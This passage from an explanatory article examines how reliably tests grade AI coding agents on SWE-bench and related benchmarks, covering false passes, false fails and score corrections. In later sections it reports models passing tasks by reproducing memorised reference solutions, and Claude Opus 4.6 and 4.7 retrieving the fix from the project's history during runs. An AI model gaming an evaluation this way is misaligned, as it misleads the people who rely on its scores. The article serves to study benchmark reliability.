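| Reverse, 100-point | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

Direct grading came closer to the tutors' average at every level of quality and on both scales. Reverse grading was too generous throughout, especially with poor code. If "passable" started at 5 out of 10, the tutors would rate the average poor answer wrong, but Reverse grading on the 100-point scale would rate it passable. One possible reason is that GPT-4 can readily repair beginners' exercises, so even serious mistakes looked easy to fix.

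Memon and Mohamed are more positive about the method than these averages justify. They write that the 100-point scale helped both methods approximate the tutors' scores, and that Reverse grading on that scale often came within 0.5 points on average. In their table, Reverse grading on that scale is 3.47 points too high for poor code, 1.69 for moderate code and 1.22 for good code. The average was further from the tutors' on the 100-point scale than on the 10-point scale in five of the six comparisons, all except Direct grading of good code, where the gap shrank from 0.29 to 0.02. They also observed that GPT-4's 10-point scores tended to cluster on 6, 7 and 8. A finer scale may spread the scores out, but it didn't make them more accurate in this study.

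Reverse grading had some advantages that the averages don't capture. Memon and Mohamed found that it was generally better at spotting logic errors, which Direct grading sometimes missed in code that looked well structured. Reverse grading also produces a list of fixes, which shows a student what to change. They don't report how many answers they graded, and all were short, artificial exercises, so the study is weak evidence about either method on larger programs or with a current model.

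## How often do tests pass wrong code?

Even when the grading program works perfectly, passing every test shows only that the code is correct on the inputs tested. `has_close_elements` has to work on any list of numbers, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Someone could write a function that passes every test but returns the wrong result for every other list. Models usually make more ordinary mistakes, like the one in the version that compares only neighbouring numbers.

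### An old problem

In 2015, researchers in program repair found that wrong code often passed their tests. Their systems received the tests along with the faulty program and tried changes until every test passed. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, most of the passing patches that Qi and colleagues examined amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug, which passes as long as no test uses that feature. Martinez and colleagues examined 84 passing patches by hand the same year and judged only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues showed that tests the repair systems hadn't seen could help catch wrong patches.

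These figures don't apply directly to SWE-bench, because a model that can't see the tests can't search for a patch that merely satisfies them, though it can still make a mistake that no test catches. Martinez and Franch (2026) observe in *What's in a Benchmark?* that software engineering researchers who submit results to SWE-bench typically separate correct patches from those that only pass the tests, while papers aimed at the AI community report only how many patches pass.

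Liu and colleagues addressed this problem for HumanEval in 2023 with EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. It creates new inputs by altering old ones, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *UTBoost*). Such a change could expose the faulty `has_close_elements`. If the list is 1.0, 3.9, 4.0, copying the first number to the end gives the list two identical numbers that aren't neighbours. With a threshold of 0.05, the faulty function then wrongly returns False. EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and models' scores fell.

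Adding tests helps only if they cover inputs on which wrong code fails. KernelBench, in which models write programs for graphics chips, compares each program's output with a reference solution's on random inputs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that KernelBench overstated the models' success rate by 31 percentage points because the inputs left out too many cases. One of their examples is the function `relu`, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A program that always returns zero would pass any number of `relu` tests if all the inputs were negative.

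### How a project's own tests miss mistakes

Contributors wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so the tests are often poor at telling whether other people's fixes are correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two weaknesses. A coverage gap is code that the fix affects but the tests never run. A semantic blind spot is a mistake that the tests miss even though they run the code, because they don't check the behaviour that would reveal it.

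*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of code that the tests never reach, from Django, a Python library for building websites. The reference solution changes `escape()`, which makes text safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, depends on what `escape()` returns, but the tests check only `escape()` itself. A patch that changes `escape()` and neglects `urlize()` therefore passes every test.

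The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a blind spot, also in Django. The issue asked for a new way of passing a password to the PostgreSQL database program, through an environment variable, which is a named piece of text that one program hands to another. Apart from the variable names, these are the lines that matter:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd         # many agents' patches
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)    # the reference solution
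```

`str` converts a value to text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so the two lines do the same thing. But if the password is the number 123456, the first line crashes the program because it puts a number where Python allows only text. Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed it.

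They count these patches as incorrect, but that is debatable. According to their summary, the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and a maintainer might reply that users should enter passwords as text. The repair is also trivial, so on a scale based on the work left to do, the patch would be passable at worst. Under the all-pass rule, however, the new test moves it from solved to unsolved.

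### Running all of the project's tests

The simplest way to look for false passes is to run tests that already exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the contributor's pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other test files cover.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every test file on patches by three coding agents from 2024. The patches had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They looked for tests that the reference solution passed and the agent's patch failed. They reran these tests 20 times on the reference solution to remove any that pass and fail at random, and ignored tests of coding conventions such as stray spaces.

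| Agent | Patches that passed | Wrong by the full test suite | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. In one, CodeStory changed how Django encodes a visitor's session data. The patch passed the selected tests, but a test in another file showed that Django's existing decoding function couldn't read the result. These results are strong because the project's developers wrote the tests without any of the agents' patches in mind. Running the other test files also doesn't require writing new tests.

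### Searching for differences from the reference solution

If no existing test exposes a mistake, someone has to write one. Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records how they reach the functions that either patch changed.
2. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
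3. For each of these, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

One issue concerned SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library, which raised an error when a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation turned off. SymPy had misidentified the coordinates as imaginary. CodeStory's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, but this also allowed points whose coordinates really are imaginary. When a test generated by PatchDiff tries to create such a point, the reference solution correctly raises an error and CodeStory's patch doesn't.

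PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 passing patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify enough. In one undecided case, a user couldn't save a Matplotlib chart to a file. Both patches fix this, but they differ in whether one component of the chart is available after reloading, which the issue doesn't mention.

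Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and added those that only the full test suite had caught. The estimate treats all the undecided patches as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is wide mostly because of vague issues, and writing more tests wouldn't narrow it.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues took a similar approach with UTBoost, which uses GPT-4o to write extra tests for an issue and runs them on the agents' patches and the reference solution. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 (7.7%) in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of more self-contained bug fixes.

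One of these tasks comes from Seaborn, another plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test removes data from both x and y. One agent's patch drops the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths, so it fails when a value is missing from x alone.

UTBoost also found false passes caused by errors in SWE-bench's grading program rather than by weak tests. The program reads test results from a text log, and it misread some entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. After correcting the program, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that the original version had wrongly marked as passing, nearly as many as the 92 that their new tests caught.

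### Attacking the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues went further with SWE-ABS, which looks for ways to fool the tests. GPT-5 first writes new tests from the issue, the original tests and the reference solution, and loosens any that seem to accept only one implementation. SWE-ABS then finds the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has run.

In the second stage, GPT-5 writes patches, called mutants, that pass the original tests but are intended to be wrong. In one task, an astronomy file format uses "NO" to mark a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No", which the original tests don't include. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether each mutant is actually wrong. If a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a mutant is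 equivalent to the reference solution but fails a new test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

The finished tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the public SWE-bench Verified ranking at the end of 2025. At least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Tests aimed at mutants accounted for much of this. The first batch of generated tests caught patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the count only to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. A test that runs a line of code does little good if it doesn't check the behaviour that is wrong.

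Harder tasks didn't have better tests. Agents score much lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. On 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the new tests rejected patches for 97 of the tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found tests with low coverage.

### Why the figures differ

These studies all concern the same benchmark, but their figures range from about 5% to about 50%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) rejects the largest share of passing patches. It uses an adversarial auditor that writes tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference solution, and any difference it finds counts against the patch.

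| Check on SWE-bench Verified | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests | Passing patches from three agents | 7.8% wrong |
| PatchDiff | The same patches | 29.6% behave differently, an estimated 11.0% wrong |
| *UTBoost* | Tasks | 5.2% have weak tests |
| *SWE-ABS* | Tasks | 50.2% have at least one newly rejected patch |
| *SWE-ABS* | Passing patches from 30 agents | 19.8% rejected |
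| *SWE-Proof* | Passing patches | 26.8% rejected |

Some of these percentages are shares of tasks and others are shares of patches. Weak tests for a task may pass many wrong patches or only one. In the 26 weak tasks that UTBoost found, 584 patches had passed and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. So although 5.2% of tasks had weak tests, the percentage of passing patches that are wrong may be different. The figure from *SWE-Proof* may be a different measure, because the paper obtains it by subtracting one pass rate from another, which would normally give a share of all tasks, in percentage points.

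How often tests pass wrong code also depends on the agent. UTBoost's tests caught patches in 26 tasks when its developers ran them on agents from 2024, but in only ten when Yu, Cao and colleagues ran them on the leading agents of 2025. Among those leading agents, OpenHands with GPT-5 lost 10.6 points under the SWE-ABS tests, while Warp, which had scored less than a point lower, lost 18.4. An evaluator therefore can't correct a ranking by subtracting the same amount from every score.

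The estimate depends most on how strict the new tests are. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected 105 and the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184, about 20 times as many. Part of that gap must come from better tests, since SWE-ABS used a stronger model and looked for weaknesses. But stricter tests may also reject patches that are different but not wrong.

### When the new tests are wrong

UTBoost, PatchDiff and SWE-ABS all use the reference solution to determine the right result, which can turn one contributor's arbitrary choice into a requirement. Yu, Cao and colleagues read through their new tests for all 500 tasks and found such requirements in 53. In one of these tasks, pytest, a program for running tests, crashed when it tried to display a certain type of data. The contributor's fix displays the data safely and also happens to cut it to 42 characters. A generated test required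 the 42-character limit, so it would reject a correct fix that displayed more.

The researchers counted the 2,184 rejections after correcting or removing these tests. With the 53 tasks left out altogether, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%. The researchers describe 53 out of 500 as a 10.6% false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be much lower or higher.

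Two of the researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest mostly to smaller mistakes such as mishandling an empty input. But they were sorting the patches by type of error and had no category for patches that were correct after all. Wang, Pradel and Liu did allow for that possibility, and couldn't decide whether two thirds of the patches they examined were correct. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches are therefore probably acceptable, and 19.78% is best read as the share that fail a stricter standard than the original tests set. The share of patches that are wrong could also be higher than 19.78%, because the new tests may still miss mistakes.

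A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but it needs a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do. In *SWE-Proof*, the auditor's tests reduced agents' average pass rate by only 0.1 points when the agents wrote formal specifications themselves, compared with 27.0 points with specifications in structured English. But ordinary bug reports don't come with a formal specification, and a proof can't show that the specification describes what the user wanted.

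### Tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents also write their own tests to decide whether a patch is finished. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. The researchers collected 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by various models, and used the official tests from each task's benchmark to label every patch correct or wrong. Agents then wrote tests for each issue, and the researchers ran them on all the patches for that task.

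| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced and let through about a quarter of the wrong patches. An evaluator without hidden tests who asked a model to write some would face the same trade-off.

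To pass a task in the last column, the tests must give the right verdict on every patch, of which there are about 133 per task on average. They must also fail on the unfixed program and pass with the reference solution. Lu, Wang and colleagues had removed tasks on which agents consistently wrote tests that met this last condition, so the remaining tasks are harder than usual. The differences between the three highest scores in the column are not statistically significant.

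Some labels may also be wrong, since they come from official tests. The researchers used a language model and a manual review to exclude tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific, but some questionable cases remain. One is an issue from the web server Caddy about a setting that lists the network addresses the server should use. The issue doesn't specify whether the order of the addresses matters or whether an empty list should cause an error. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't check the order, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

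## How often do tests fail correct code, and what do both errors do to a score?

A single input on which the code goes wrong proves a false pass. A false fail is harder to prove because, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, code that fails its tests may be wrong. Someone has to decide what the task description required and whether the code did it. Much of the evidence on false fails therefore comes from people rereading benchmark tasks.

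### Why correct code fails

Some tests check for a detail that the task description doesn't include. It can be a name, like `get_annotation` in the pylint task, or a value. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's examples, Django crashed when someone submitted a date with a very large year. The only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash, but the test requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

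Other tests check behaviour that nobody asked the model for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a was a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported problems, and its tests cover all three. The SWE-bench task uses those tests but describes only the first problem. When OpenAI ran models on the task, the models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

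A scikit-learn task from the original SWE-bench has both faults. A user noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the contributors had agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model that made `copy` work would fail, and so would one that gave the right warning in different words.

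Occasionally a task's description contradicts its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two.

### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI first measured the problem in 2024 by having software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and treated a 2 or 3 as disqualifying. By this standard, 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests and 38.3% had unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and acknowledged that some of them were probably sound, since one developer's objection was enough to rule a task out.

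The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on these 500 and 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the screening had missed a lot. It looked at the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

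| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated detail ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check unrequested behaviour ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the tasks OpenAI audited, but 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose the audited tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and such tasks are the most likely to have unfair tests. The true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Their tests accept what o3 wrote, but might reject a correct answer written differently.

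### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has longer tasks drawn from the history of public and private projects. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

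OpenAI describes four main kinds of fault:

- The tests are too strict, so they enforce details that the description doesn't specify.
- The description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- The description is misleading, or contradicts the tests.

OpenAI summarises the two reviews as showing that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The 30% counts tasks rather than answers and includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, so it isn't a rate of false fails. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

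### How did models score 80%?

If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Yet OpenAI notes that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure matches GPT-5's result when Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that maintains the benchmark, introduced it. The second matches Claude Mythos 5's score in a table published by R&D World (2026). Part of the rise may come from differences in how the two companies ran their models. In September 2026, the software vendor Morph listed a company-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the best score in Scale's standard set-up was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

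A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every task that OpenAI's engineers considered sound, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 they called broken. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible.

Weak tests explain some of this, because a task with low coverage is broken but easier to pass than it should be. But even without the tasks that reviewers faulted mainly for low coverage, the ceiling is about 75% to 77%, so models must also be passing tests that are too strict.

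A test that requires a particular error message or order of results rejects some correct answers, but a model that follows the project's habits may happen to make the same choice as the contributor and pass. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in which the tests required a choice the issue left open and nearly all the leading agents passed anyway.

A model can also pass by using a memorized answer. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

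OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out details they shouldn't know. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their reference solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and exact code change when given only the task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

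Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the benefit in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. In a first experiment, people showed each model a task's ID and a few pieces of the issue, gradually revealed more, and looked for details in the model's replies that the prompt hadn't mentioned. For every model, more than 65% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled lines of the patch or information about the tests. The larger figure includes cases where the model only named the file or function that needed changing, which a model that knew the project well might work out from the issue.

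In the main experiment, the researchers disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the issue, reordered functions, rewrote the code near the bug and changed names throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The disguise didn't lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so it probably doesn't itself make tasks much harder. The drop can't all be attributed to memorised solutions, though, because changing the names would also hinder a model that was merely familiar with Django.

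Models can also look up the answer. The SWE-Bench Pro environment contained each project's full change history, including the fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark, reviewed runs by several models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had retrieved the fix in more than 12% of theirs. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved the fix in the runs reviewed. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models could look up the fixes.

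A copied or memorised fix is correct code, so it isn't a false pass. The score is still misleading if the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on a problem nobody has solved. Strict tests make this worse, because a model that was exposed to the contributor's fix can reproduce the unstated details the tests require, while an equally capable model that wasn't may miss them.

### Loosening the tests

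Aggarwal and Hu used two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, instead of human reviewers to look for overly strict tests. Each judge received the task description and the tests, and rated whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the project but hadn't seen the tests or the original fix. A score of 1 or 2 means every such fix would pass, 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid choices, and 4 means they check how the developer wrote the fix. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both judges gave it a 3 or 4.

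The judges were tested on 206 tasks whose status was already known from human audits and agents' results. They flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. They flagged 117 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 258 (35%) in SWE-Bench Pro. The known tasks were clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is uncertain, and none of the known-fair tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro.

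On average, the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That could mean the tests reject correct patches, or just that the flagged tasks are harder. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded the patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests.

They kept a loosened set of tests only if it still failed on the unfixed project and still accepted both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. For comparison, they also loosened tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, because looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fair.

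| | Flagged by both judges | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with patches to regrade | 108 | 79 |
| Patches regraded | 2,186 | 417 |
| Patches that passed, main comparison | 61% | 29% |
| Patches that passed when Claude could decline and didn't see the judges' reasons | 49% | 0% |

In the main comparison, Claude saw the judges' reasons for flagging a task, but on unflagged tasks it had to loosen one requirement whether or not it saw a problem. In the last row, it received the same instructions for flagged and unflagged tasks, and it changed none of the tests for the 79 unflagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges, so that row is less independent than it looks.

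Some of the newly accepted patches are clearly correct. In one Django task, a username field had lost its maximum length on the web page. The original test requires Django to store the limit as the number 255. Many agents stored the text "255", which produces an identical page. Of 23 such failing patches, 22 passed when the test checked the page instead.

But loosening a test can also let wrong code through. Another pylint issue was a request for the program to stop storing its data in a folder directly under the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the folder for temporary cached files instead, and none of the 30 leading agents passed it. The loosened test accepts almost any full path that includes the name pylint and avoids the old location. All 30 agents' patches pass it, including one that uses the folder named in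 the issue. A patch that put the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, but it would be wrong because nothing in the issue supports using that location.

The three checks can't prevent this. They confirm that the loosened tests accept patches already known to pass and still reject the original bug, but they don't cover the many possible partial fixes. Of the 120 patches that passed in the main comparison's control group, 96 came from five unflagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each, and in four of the five tasks these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered.

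If every newly accepted patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each agent's score would rise by 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 agents would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

### Combining the two errors

To work out the net effect of false passes and false fails on a score, an evaluator needs three quantities:

- p is the true success rate, the share of answers that are correct.
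- a is the chance that the tests pass a wrong answer.
- b is the chance that the tests fail a correct answer.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and the tests pass 25% of wrong answers (a = 0.25) and fail 10% of correct ones (b = 0.10). The tests then fail 6 of the 60 correct answers and pass 10 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
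| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The observed score, q, is the share that pass:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first part is the correct answers that pass and the second is the wrong answers that pass. Here it gives 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. Multiplying out the brackets gives q = a + p(1 − a − b), and solving for p gives a way to correct the score:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

With these numbers, p = (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.60. If a and b added up to 1, the formula would divide by zero. Such tests would pass correct and wrong code equally often, so the score would contain no information about the model.

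Although 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, the score of 64% is only four points too high because the errors mostly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel to the same extent for another model. The next table shows the results of the same tests for a weaker model and a stronger one.

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of passing answers that are wrong | Share of failing answers that are correct |
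|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 64.0% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 83.5% | 3.0% | 54.5% |

The tests raise the weak model's score by 18 points and lower the strong one's by 6.5, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 45.5. In general, the tests multiply any difference between models by 1 − a − b, which is 0.65 here, so a real lead of ten points looks like 6.5. Dividing by 0.65 to correct for this also magnifies chance variation, so an uncertainty of three points in the observed score becomes 4.6 points in the corrected one.

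Nearly all of the weak model's failures are genuine, while more than half of the strong model's are correct answers that the tests rejected. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of tasks rather than answers, but the same reasoning helps explain why it was so high. As models solve more of the sound tasks, faulty tasks make up a larger share of those still unsolved.

Sampling several answers per task changes how much each error affects the score. A larger k in pass@k gives wrong code more chances to pass, and one false pass is enough to count the task as solved. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess a detail that the tests require but the task doesn't state. They don't help if the tests reject every correct answer the model is likely to write.

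### Which rates the studies report

The second column from the right in the table above, the share of passing answers that are wrong, is easy to confuse with a. In the worked example, the tests pass 10 of the 40 wrong answers, so a is 25%. Those 10 are among 64 passing answers, so the share of passing answers that are wrong is 15.6%. Most studies of false passes report this second kind of figure, since they start from patches that passed and look for mistakes. The estimates of 11.0% from PatchDiff and about 20% from *SWE-ABS* are both of this kind.

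Using such a figure for *a* in the formula gives the wrong result. In the example, replacing 0.25 with 0.156 gives a corrected score of 65% rather than 60%. The share also depends on the model. It ranges from 3.0% to 52.6% in the table even though the tests are the same, so an evaluator can't apply one model's share to another.

An evaluator who has audited a sample of one model's passing answers and a sample of its failing answers can correct the score more simply. In the example, 84.4% of the 64 passing answers (54) and 16.7% of the 36 failing answers (6) are correct, for a total of 60. This method needs no estimate of a or b, but someone has to repeat the audit for each model.

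Datacurve's May 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro examined both kinds of error. Ten model configurations attempted each of 30 random tasks three times, for a total of 900 runs. An LLM judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve summarises the result as "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", while VentureBeat reports 8.5% and 24%.

VentureBeat writes that the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, but it's unclear what these are percentages of. If they were a and b, the error rates among wrong and correct implementations, the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. VentureBeat reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. That matches the sum of the two figures, 32.5%, which is the overall error rate only if both are shares of all the runs.

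The difference affects the correction. Suppose the models' average score in the audit was 50%. If the figures are a and b, the true success rate was about 61%. If they are shares of all runs, it was 50 − 8.5 + 24, or about 66%. Either way, the tests understated the models' success rate. The evidence is limited because it rests on 30 tasks and an LLM judge's verdicts. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the audit alongside its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.

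Aggarwal and Hu's results give a rough estimate of b for SWE-bench Verified. The agent that gained most from the loosened tests went from 359 solved tasks to 419. If all 419 patches are correct, the original tests had rejected 60 of them, or 14%. For the agent that gained least, the original tests had rejected 33 of 406, or 8%. The real rates would be lower if some newly accepted patches are wrong, and higher if some patches that originally passed are wrong.

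These agents were mostly from 2025, and b seems to have fallen since. A model that solves every task correctly can score at most 1 − b, so Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% implies that the tests rejected no more than about 4.5% of its correct answers. The tests hadn't changed, but newer models may be better at predicting the contributors' choices, or they may have memorized more of them.

### Testing the tests

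Evaluators can check for both errors before they publish a benchmark. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks for existing projects, each with its own grader. Every grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a change that does nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which the grader must classify correctly. Some are alternative solutions, which would expose a grader that accepts only the reference solution. Others are lazy or adversarial patches, which would expose one that is too lenient. A few chosen patches can reveal a fault in a grader, but they can't show how often it misgrades the code that models write.

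Maintainers of a benchmark already in use can loosen the tests, add the missing requirements to the description, or drop the task. Adding requirements doesn't always work. SWE-Bench Pro already gives models a list of requirements and function names with each issue, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged 35% of its tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

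However, a cleaner subset can be much easier. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 13% of the tasks that developers had expected to take less than 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. Dropping the flagged tasks would leave 168 of the 194 quickest tasks, but only 19 of the 45 longest.

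## Do human reviewers agree with the tests?

People who work with code usually want to know more than whether it is correct. A programmer wants to know how much work a model's answer will save, and a maintainer has to decide whether to add a patch to a project. When researchers asked them these questions, their judgments differed from the test results. In 2022, programmers found many answers useful even though they failed the tests, and in a study published in 2026, maintainers rejected most of the patches that had passed.

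### Failing code that programmers found useful

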